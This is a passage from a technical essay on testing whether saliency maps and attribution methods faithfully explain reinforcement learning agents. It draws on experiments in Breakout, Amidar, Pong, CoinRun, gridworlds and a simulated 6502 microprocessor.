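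If the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, and the maps are right about the network, then the tunnel should have been about equally bright on both sides. It wasn't, so at least one of these assumptions is false. A blur map measures how the output changes when someone blurs a patch, and it can't be wrong about that. So for the blur maps, the false assumption is fairly clearly the one about aiming, unless blur somehow hides a tunnel better on one side of the screen than on the other.

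Mirroring only the bricks is a weaker test than mirroring everything, because the ball and paddle stay where they were. An agent that did aim at tunnels would then need a different shot, and its logits might depend on the tunnel to a different degree.

None of this measures where the agent sends the ball. Tosch and colleagues measured that in an agent they had trained with another algorithm, PPO. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, so that one more hit would complete the tunnel, and counted how many steps the agent took to hit that last brick. The median ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a bit more slowly. The remaining bricks took about equally long. When the researchers watched the agent play, it hit the ball to the same predictable places whatever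 the wall looked like. For this agent, at least, these results are stronger evidence against aiming than a change in a saliency map, because the experiment tests the $B$ in the template directly.

### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to walk along every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as bright as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have memorised a route and be using the score to tell how far along it was. They tested this by changing the score in four ways:

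- **Fixed:** choose a number from 0 to 200 and display it for the whole game.
- **Decremented:** start at 3,000 and subtract between 1 and 20 at every step.
- **Intermittent reset:** set the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** set the score to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.

They ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 steps of each game. The agent's total reward changed under every manipulation, usually because it died early, and the two erratic displays made it play worse. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game.

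They then measured how far the reward and the brightness each departed from the unaltered game, and correlated the two. For object maps, the correlation was 0.041 with a fixed score, 0.119 with a decreasing one, 0.142 with a random one and 0.274 with resets. Even the largest of these accounts for less than 8% of the variance. For blur maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02. For gradient maps, they give figures for three of the manipulations, all between 0.26 and 0.29.

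They write that all but one of the object-map correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table only the fixed score gives an insignificant result (p = 0.20). Neither version means much, because the p-values match what about 1,000 independent measurements would give, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. They also set the brightness to zero and carried the last reward forward after an early death, which could produce a weak correlation by itself. The small size of the correlations is more informative than their significance.

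Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, which seems right. The brightness of the digits indicates how much hiding them would change the output, but not how the network uses them. Two different scores can affect the logits equally strongly yet lead the agent to make different moves.

This isn't a failure of the map, however. The digits were bright, and tampering with them changed how well the agent played, which is what we would expect if the agent uses them. If anything, the experiment supports the idea that the agent uses the score to find its way, though an agent that is merely thrown off by unfamiliar numbers would also play worse. (The score never starts at 3,000 in a normal game, so even a picture that the game draws correctly can be off-distribution.)

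The first two answers are also nearly the same for the score. If the game uses the score only for display, changing it affects only the digits. The state intervention is then the same as a pixel intervention, with the advantage that the game can draw the replacement.

### Enemy distance in Amidar

The third case study concerns the claim that the agent identifies enemies close to it and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. They recorded 1,000 frames of one game and calculated the correlation between each enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. Then they moved the enemies closer or farther away and recalculated it. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter.

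| Enemy | Object map, recorded play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, recorded play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues write that there was no correlation even in recorded play. This is mostly fair for the object maps, apart from enemy 4. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because the p-value beside it is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a far smaller p-value.) But in the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when near, which matches the impression a viewer gets. When the experimenters set the distance themselves, this pattern disappeared for every enemy except the first.

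The blur maps are a stronger argument for intervention than the object maps that Atrey and colleagues chose for their main text. They show a correlation without direct causation, like the one between stained fingers and lung cancer, which arises because smoking causes both. Perhaps close encounters tend to happen in parts of the board where the network is sensitive to enemies regardless of how close they are.

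The experiment doesn't show whether the agent avoids enemies. A network could use an enemy's position equally at every distance, so that the enemy's brightness on the saliency map never changed, and still steer the player away in time. Testing avoidance requires a change that lasts, which is difficult in Amidar. Tosch and colleagues found that its enemies follow fixed routes, which the game seems to read from a table, so a moved enemy jumps back to its route at the next step. The move lasts long enough to make a saliency map of one frame, but not to observe how the agent reacts.

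Tosch and colleagues got around this by replacing the rule that moves the enemies. In one version, enemies turned randomly at every junction, and in another they chased the player whenever they had a clear line of sight. An agent trained on the fixed routes coped surprisingly well when all the enemies started close to it, but only because it used the jump button to get past them. Without the button, it soon died under every rule except the one it had trained on. They take this to mean that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths and not necessarily learned to avoid enemies.

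### What survives of the criticism

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools, and that people can't trust them to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. The case studies support this as a warning about interpretation. A bright tunnel did not mean that the agent aimed at tunnels, and nobody could tell from the brightness of the score how the agent would play with a different score. They recommend treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing these separately, which doesn't depend on the assumption that saliency should be invariant.

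None of the three case studies compares a map with an independent measurement of how the pixels affect the output, so they don't show that the maps were wrong about the pixels.

Atrey and colleagues also grant that the concepts an agent has learned may be quite different from the variables in the game, and they say this mismatch is part of what their method examines. I put more weight on it than they do. A network may have learned something like "bricks missing at the upper right" and nothing that corresponds to "tunnel". A test for tunnels will then fail, even if the map accurately shows what the network uses.

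They also concede that one could produce all the altered Breakout frames by editing the picture, without access to the game state. Their objection to pixel edits therefore applies only to edits, such as blur, that make pictures the game can't draw.

### Pong with a lazy opponent

The first section imagined a Pong network that responded only to the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found real agents that come close to this. Their agents choose moves with a readable decision tree, using the positions of objects and the distances between them. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, sampled every tenth frame, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball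 and the opponent's paddle.

To see whether ordinary image-based agents had learned the same trick, they altered the opponent. In one version the opponent still played but was invisible, which changes only the picture. The scores of agents trained on normal Pong fell to the level of random play. In another, called lazy enemy, the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. This changes the game itself, and the emulator draws the result.

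Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, explain how to make such changes in the original games, without rewriting them as ToyBox does. They find the place in the console's memory that holds a variable and overwrite it while the game runs. The right place can be hard to find. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and writing to one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. For the lazy opponent, they keep writing the paddle's old height into the other place while the ball is moving towards the agent.

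A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO on normal Pong averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the altered game is winnable. Random play scored −20.1. A few human players scored about the same in both versions, with −13.7 in normal Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent.

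*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six kinds of agent, most of them trained for 200 million frames. The table gives their average scores over 30 games, leaving out the best and worst quarter. It also includes a version of Boxing in which the two boxers swap positions.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, lazy opponent | Boxing | Boxing, positions swapped |
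|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 92 | 47 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 77 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 99 | 57 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 94 | 94 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 96 | 67 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 95 | 46 |

Five of the six agents collapsed against the lazy opponent, but IMPALA, which has a more complex network, lost only three points. Therefore, only some Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle.

Swapping the boxers in Boxing preserves the game's semantics about as well as any change could, but five of the six agents scored much worse afterwards. Their policies were not invariant to the swap, so there is no reason to expect correct saliency maps of these agents to be invariant either.

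### Does a lower score reveal what the agent uses?

Blüml and colleagues ran tests like these on 17 games, which they altered in about 30 ways, mostly to make them simpler. Every kind of agent did significantly worse overall. About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person practised the normal version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played that version for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The researchers reason that if people do no worse, the altered game can't be harder, so any agent that fails must have been choosing its moves for the wrong reasons.

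This inference works for Pong but not for every game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her, and she also gets points for punching the monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the dangers, the score of their HackAtari agents fell from 1,838 to 0, while people's scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. Agents trained on the safe version from the start also scored 0. The normal agents had learned to score by punching monkeys and had not learned another way, so their failure without monkeys doesn't show which parts of the picture they were using.

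The same difficulty affects any state intervention measured by score, because changing the game also changes which points are available. Training a new agent on the altered game, as Delfosse and colleagues did, is a useful control. Changes that affect only an object's appearance avoid the problem. When Blüml and colleagues turned the paddle and ball in Breakout red, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. When they turned all the bricks red, it scored 413. This agent depends heavily on the shade of the paddle or ball but hardly at all on the shade of the bricks.

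Delfosse and colleagues also made saliency maps for the image-based Pong agents. Both paddles and the ball were bright, which suggests that the agents watch everything a good player would. They argue that this casts doubt on whether such maps are faithful. But the maps were right about the opponent's paddle, since changing its movement ruined the agents' play. The mistake was to assume that the agents used the paddle as a person would. The agents may also have made some use of the ball, since they still did better than random play against the lazy opponent. Testing this would require moving the ball while the opponent's paddle stays where it is. The hidden and lazy opponent variants don't do this, because neither changes the ball.

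## Third answer: a feature matters if losing it changes the return

An agent's score in an altered game can fall because the agent relied on the wrong thing or because the altered game offers fewer points. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by leaving the game unchanged. It withholds part of the agent's information and calculates how much return the agent loses.

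Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), gives each feature of the agent's input a number for its contribution. A feature might be the x coordinate of a position or the contents of one square on a board. Pixels could in principle be features too, but none of their examples uses them.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the extended 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues use a driverless car to separate three things one might want to explain. The car follows road signs that each show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and the car turns left and reaches its destination. Turning left at the first junction would have led there by an equally long route, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the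 map and ended the trip.

The first sign matters to the car's behaviour because it made the car turn right, but it doesn't matter to the outcome, since the other turn would have been just as good. It also matters to predictions of the outcome, because anyone who reads "10 miles" will expect a longer trip than someone who reads "2 miles", whether or not the car uses the distance.

### What the agent does without a feature

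A policy trained on complete inputs doesn't specify what to do when some of them are missing. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the agent on fewer features, but the new agent would be solving a different problem and might act very differently from the original. They also considered using a special value for "unknown", but an agent trained without this value won't necessarily treat it as unknown.

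They settled on an average over the states that match what the agent still knows:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $C$ is the set of known features and $s_C$ their values in state $s$. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the fraction of the agent's time in states with those values that it spends in $s'$. Following this rule means picking a random moment from the agent's play that matches those values and doing what the agent would do there. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule based only on the known features has a lower mean squared error relative to the original action probabilities.

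For an Atari agent, this would mean showing the network a frame from another moment of its own games. The game can produce such a frame and the agent has seen it before, so the usual objection to blurring or blacking out parts of the image doesn't apply.

The local measure, $v_s(C)$, is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else. For the global measure, the agent follows $\pi_C$ in every state. Some features, such as an ambulance behind a car, matter a great deal in a few situations. Only the global measure adds up the effects of features such as road markings, which matter a little in very many situations.

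Beechey and colleagues average each feature's global contributions over the states the agent visits, which gives one number per feature for the whole task. The same method wouldn't work for contributions to behaviour (an action's probability) or predictions (an estimate of the return). They prove that these contributions always average to exactly zero over those states, because each one is a deviation from the agent's own average.

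### The Shapley value

How much an agent loses without one feature depends on which others it can still see. If the car can read the distance, it may not need the arrow. The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, deals with this by averaging over all the possibilities. For feature $i$ in a set $F$ of features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

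The bracket is what the agent gains by learning feature $i$ when it already knows the features in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $C$ come before $i$. With only two features, $i$ and $j$, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{j\})\big]$$

Suppose the reward is −1 for each turn, plus 10 for arriving. At the second junction, the correct left turn gives a return of 9 and the wrong turn gives −1. The car passes each junction once per trip, so when neither feature is known, it turns left half the time under the averaging rule, for an expected return of 4. Either the arrow or the distance alone identifies the junction and raises the return to 9. Each feature therefore contributes ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 2.5.

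The same calculation works for behaviour if we replace the return with the probability of the car's actual turn, and for predictions if we replace it with an estimate of the return. The two features contribute equally in each case.

| What $v$ measures | Arrow and distance at the first junction | Arrow and distance at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
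| Outcome: expected return | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

The predictions are negative at the first junction because 8, the return from there, is below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions.

Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the difference in $v$ between knowing every feature and knowing none. Features that always add the same amount have equal contributions, and a feature that never adds anything has a contribution of zero. If $v$ is a weighted sum of two other functions, each feature's contribution is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those functions. These conditions determine the contributions for a given $v$, but not whether $v$ is the right choice.

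### Why the value function is not enough

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues use two small examples to show that this doesn't reveal what the agent needs in order to do well, even though the value function estimates how well the agent will do.

Gridworld-A is two squares wide and three high, with the goal along the top row. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares (states 1 and 2), and states 3 and 4 are directly above them. Every move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so going north gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The agent visits the four states equally often.

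In state 1, the y coordinate is 1. When neither coordinate is known, the value estimate is the average over all four states, (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5. Learning y narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 8, a change of −0.5. If x is already known, only states 1 and 3 are possible and the estimate is 8.5. Learning y then lowers it to 8. Both changes are −0.5, so y contributes −0.5 to the value estimate for state 1.

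But north is the best move in every state. An agent that knows neither coordinate still goes north and gets the full return of 8 from state 1. The contributions of x and y to the return are therefore both zero.

Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite error. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the value function is zero everywhere. Explaining the value function therefore gives all nine squares a contribution of zero, even in a position where the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. When Beechey and colleagues explain the return in that position instead, the opponent's two squares get the largest contributions, because an agent that can't see them may fail to block and so lose the game.

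A value map of an Atari agent can therefore be bright over something that doesn't affect the score, or dark over something that does.

We also can't learn how much a feature contributes to the return by explaining the action probabilities. In one state of another small grid, Gridworld-C, the x coordinate adds more than the y coordinate to the probability of the best move. But the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst move more likely.

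All three explanations can differ for the same position. Beechey and colleagues find this in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the agent guesses a two-letter code made of As and Bs. Before the first guess, the agent can tell from the empty bottom row that the game has just begun. The empty row contributes positively to the probability of the agent's opening guess and negatively to the estimated return, because wrong guesses may lie ahead. It contributes nothing to the actual return, because all opening guesses are equally good.

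### Negative contributions

Information can also make an agent do worse. In Gridworld-B, the agent starts in state 1 or in state 2, which is just east of state 1. From state 2, it can reach the goal by going straight north through states 3 and 4. From state 1, it has to go east first, and a move north gives a reward of -1 and leaves it where it was. Beechey and colleagues report the returns below, from which the contributions can be calculated.

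| Features known in this state | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 6.83 |
| x only | 6 | 7 |
| y only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |
| **Contribution of x** | 4 | 0.33 |
| **Contribution of y** | 2 | −0.17 |

In normal play the agent spends a seventh of its time in state 1 and two sevenths in each of states 2, 3 and 4. If it knows neither x nor y, it goes north with probability 6/7. North is the right move in state 2. If the agent learns y there, it knows only that it is in the bottom row, in state 1 or 2, and the probability of going north falls to 2/3. Knowing y therefore makes the agent less likely to choose the right move in state 2, even though the information is true. Over the whole task, Beechey and colleagues report global contributions of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

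Their Minesweeper has 16 squares, two hidden mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, the same square contributes far more than any other. In the first position, the square is unopened, and opening it is the best move. In the second position, it shows a number, which is the only clue that determines where the second mine is. Several other squares reveal where the first mine is, so none of them is essential.

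The two squares over mines have negative contributions in the second position. Beechey and colleagues suspected that knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this by explaining the action probabilities, and found it was true of every unopened square. It was also true in the first position, but the square over the first mine does not have a negative contribution there. Seeing that this square is unopened also makes the agent much more likely to open the best square, which outweighs the added risk. Beechey and colleagues could not have learned this from the contributions to the return alone.

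In Taxi, the agent drives on a grid to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Before the pick-up, knowing the passenger's location contributes a lot to the return, but knowing the destination contributes negatively because an agent that knows only the destination tends to drive there without the passenger.

The original paper also reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more than its x coordinate. It explained that an agent given x but not y might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and lose 10 points. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two numbers. They maintain that their reasoning was not entirely wrong, but that it considered only some of the combinations that go into a Shapley value. Their mistake shows how easily people can find a convincing explanation for a wrong number, even in a problem with four features.

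### How much depends on the averaging rule

The most serious objection to SVERL concerns its assumption about what an agent does without a feature. Beechey and colleagues use the car to show why this matters. Suppose the car reads only the arrow and turns at random if it can't see one. At the second junction, the car loses 5 points on average without the arrow and none without the distance, so the contributions should be 5 and 0. The averaging rule gives 2.5 and 2.5 because a distance of 2 miles always comes with a left arrow on this car's trips, so the rule treats the car as if it could work out the turn from the distance.

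The rule depends only on what the agent does in the states it visits, so it can't distinguish a car that ignores the distance from one that uses it if both take the same turns in normal driving. Janzing and colleagues' example of two correlated inputs has the same problem. As in their example, filling in the missing values independently of the known ones would solve it, but it would also produce signs that don't exist on the route, such as a right arrow with 2 miles.

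Beechey and colleagues defend the averaging rule by arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, and that neural networks rarely ignore an input completely. They accept that other rules may suit other purposes, as long as people understand which one they are using. This is reasonable, but under the averaging rule a SVERL contribution measures how useful a feature's information is to an idealised agent that imitates the real one. The real network might lose a different amount of return without that feature.

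The contributions also depend on whether the agent has memory. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, the return with nothing known is 0 because the agent forgets each failure and walks into the wall six times on average before it happens to go east. An agent with memory could infer after one failure that it was in state 1, since north works everywhere else on its route. Its return would be 6 − 6/7 ≈ 5.14 with nothing known and 6 − 2/3 ≈ 5.33 with only y known. The contributions would then be about 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y, so x would matter eight times as much as y instead of twice as much, even though the grid and the original policy are the same.

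### Why pixels are poor units

Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that SVERL may be hard to interpret with thousands of features, as in vision, and suggest finding the contributions of groups of features instead. With pixels, the averaging rule also causes a problem. If the agent can see almost all of a frame, often no other frame in its recorded play will match, so hiding one more pixel changes nothing. A pixel therefore gets most of its credit from cases where nearly everything else is hidden. In a deterministic game, a single digit of the score display may then be enough to identify the moment, in which case the display gets credit whether or not the network uses it.

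The local measure also suits board games better than Atari. One wrong move in Minesweeper ends the game, but an Atari agent makes thousands of moves and can usually recover from a bad one. Even hiding the whole picture for one decision would therefore barely affect the return in most frames, and an experimenter would have to play many games to detect the difference.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) puts the computation for one exact explanation at $2^n$ times the number of states, where $n$ is the number of features. For Minesweeper, this is 65,536 × 175,000, or about 11 billion. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each combination of a state and a set of known features has its own expected return, which must be estimated by playing or by learning.

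### Learning the contributions instead of calculating them

FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains three neural networks to estimate these quantities. The first learns the averaging rule by predicting the agent's action probabilities from a state with some features blanked out. States that look the same after blanking get the same prediction, so the best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is exactly $\pi_C$. The second network learns the expected return when the agent follows $\pi_C$ in one chosen state. The third uses these returns to learn the Shapley values of all the features at once.

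Beechey and Şimşek checked the estimates against exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks, so a typical error was less than 0.1 in a game where a wrong guess lowers the return by 1. However, the errors accumulate. The later networks were less accurate when they learned from the earlier networks' estimates than from exact values.

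They then trained the networks that explain behaviour, though not those that explain outcomes, on much larger versions of the game.

| Features | States (at least) | Updates to learn the averaging rule | Updates to learn the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

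Training time hardly grew with the size of the game. But nobody can calculate the exact values for games this large, so the results show that training converges, but not whether it converges to the right answer. The third network could be learning a very good explanation of the first network's mistakes. The contributions did look sensible in one position from the largest game, where the recent guesses that determined the code had the most influence, while a redundant early guess and the unused rows had almost none.

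The paper also tests a shortcut that skips the first network. In place of each average over matching states, the third network is trained on the agent's action probabilities in one randomly chosen matching state. These samples are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the small game, this halved the training time and gave results as accurate as training on exact averages. However, finding a matching state is easy in a game with 53 states and much harder with images. Beechey and Şimşek leave continuous state spaces to future work because stored experience covers them too thinly. Their largest game has 36 features, compared with 28,224 input numbers for an Atari agent.

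### Blinding a network to buzzsaws

Researchers can also use return to test an image-based agent without Shapley values or an averaging rule. For example, in *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited an agent's network so that it could no longer properly detect one kind of object, then counted how often the agent failed.

Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it has to reach a coin at the end of each level without touching stationary buzzsaws or moving enemies. The game generates a new layout for every level, so the agent can't memorise a route. The network has no memory and sees one 64-by-64 colour image at a time. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the agent gets nothing if it fails a level.

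Hilton and colleagues first used integrated gradients to find which signals in a hidden layer influenced the network's value estimate. This layer produces 32 numbers at each location in the image. They grouped the influential signals into a few patterns and looked at the images that activated each pattern most strongly. One pattern responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

This gives a claim that someone can test: the network uses a particular pattern $v$ to detect buzzsaws. To test it, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignores whatever part of its input lies along $v$. They did this by multiplying the weights by the matrix

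$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes the component along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They didn't retrain the agent, and the buzzsaws remained in both the game and the picture. They also ran the original network with the buzzsaws invisible but still deadly. Each test covered 10,000 levels.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or multiple causes |
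|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Network edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Network edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no noticeable effect on other kinds of failure. If it had damaged the network in general, the agent should have run into enemies more often as well. The second edit was less precise, since failures from enemies moving right rose from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase.

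Making the buzzsaws invisible shows what happens when the agent gets no visual information about them. Compared with the original network, invisibility raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points and the edit raised it by 12.4, or about 39% as much. Repeating the edit brought this figure to no more than about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Their attribution had identified a signal that matters to the agent's success but missed others.

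The patterns came from the value estimate, which, as Gridworld-A and tic-tac-toe show, need not reflect what an agent needs in order to do well. Editing the network and measuring its failures tested that need directly. Because the edits changed the network itself, the result doesn't depend on a guess about how an agent would behave without the information. However, the test concerns a kind of object over thousands of levels, so it can confirm that the network uses a particular signal to avoid buzzsaws, but not that a map has coloured the right pixels in any one frame.

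## Fourth answer: the truth must be known from how the system was built

The CoinRun researchers couldn't look up how many signals their network used to detect buzzsaws, because the network had learned its method in training and nobody had a description of it.

According to the fourth answer, we can check an explanation of how a system works only if we already know how it works from some other source. Agreement between saliency methods isn't enough, because three methods that all highlight the ball may share the same flaw. People who take this view want to test the methods on systems that somebody designed and understands. Suitable systems are hard to find. A short decision tree has a known mechanism, but it is so simple that explaining it hardly tests a method. Trained networks are complicated enough, but we don't have a known mechanism to compare the explanation with.

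### Brain research on a games console

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600. Visual6502, a group of enthusiasts and engineers, had removed the chip's casing, photographed it through a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections. Their simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games.

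Electrical engineers can describe this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods would produce a description like this.

They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. To imitate brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first picture.

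| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two of the three | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors. The transistors do simple jobs, such as adding two bits, and a game fails to start without one if its opening instructions happen to need that job. Neuroscientists have long relied on such inferences. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes damaging one element at a time as the main framework of lesion research, which has kept its authority because it indicates whether an element is necessary. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already made fun of the idea. In the story, a neuropsychologist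 collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. She correctly identifies the video card as necessary for the display, because all the computers with display problems have damage to it, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

Methods based only on observing the chip did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these and knew from the chip's design that none directly helped set the brightness. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An algorithm that grouped transistors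 by their connections found several types, though the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods find real structure but fall far short of the description that engineering students learn. They suggest using the chip to screen methods before trusting them on brains. They also admit that their experiment covers only the start-up of three games, and that damaging transistors would be more informative if the experimenter controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

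The damage experiment's results were still correct. Forcing certain transistors on does stop one game from starting while the other two still start. But it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's job from the effect of breaking it. A saliency map has one number per pixel, which can represent the size of an effect but not a job. The chip study therefore doesn't undermine measuring how pixels affect a network's output, but it gives reason to doubt that even a complete list of those effects would explain how the agent plays.

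*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to Jonas and Kording, complicates the idea of a "known" system. It treats reverse engineering as producing a short summary that stays faithful to the system, so a stored simulation of the whole system doesn't count. By this standard, neither the full wiring diagram of the 6502 chip nor the weights of an Atari network are explanations, although anyone who has the weights can calculate everything the network does. We also have the engineers' summary of the chip, but no equivalent for the network.

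### Hint pixels

Experimenters can also try to create a known mechanism by planting a cue. Greydanus and colleagues did this in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders by adding hint pixels to the top of every frame, with one position for each action. Only the position for the action that a strong expert agent considered most probable was lit (one-hot coding).

They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames by supervised learning, without reward. Control agents went through the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they could learn nothing from them. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. Saliency maps made with the blur method showed a clear difference in all three games, with the agents that had informative hints responding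 to the hint pixels.

The maps also changed how people judged the agents. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hinted agent and a control agent playing Breakout. Without maps, 15 students thought the hinted agent had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control agent. With maps, 8 chose the hinted agent and 18 chose the control agent, and two thirds of the students said the hinted agent mainly used the hint pixels.

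Greydanus and colleagues say that this validates their method because it finds regions "that we already know to be important". But they knew only that the hints were sufficient, since an agent could copy the expert's preferred move from the hint and ignore the game. An agent could also learn to play well from the game alone, as the control agents did, so we can't tell from a high score which source a hinted agent used. In some frames, the maps of hinted agents were also bright over the ball. Those agents may have used both the hint and the ball, or the maps may have been wrong about the ball, and the experiment's design doesn't let us tell which.

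The hinted agents very plausibly used the hints, since that was by far the easiest way to reduce their training error. But planting a cue shows only that the network could have learned to depend on it and that training rewarded doing so. Testing whether the trained network does depend on the cue requires changing the cue and seeing whether the network's output changes.

A simple experiment would be to light the hint for down in a frame where the expert would go up, leaving everything else unchanged. An agent that relies on the hint will go down, and one that relies on the ball will still go up. An agent that uses both may follow the hint in some frames and not in others, which would give a frame-by-frame answer to check the maps against. One can also keep the hint and swap in a different game scene.

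Such a test would not show the control agents unfamiliar pictures, because random hints had already appeared with every kind of scene. The hinted agents never saw a hint that contradicted the scene, except when the expert made a mistake, so they might respond to one oddly. Training them with hints that are wrong one time in ten would make contradictions familiar, but it would also give them a reason to rely on the hint less.

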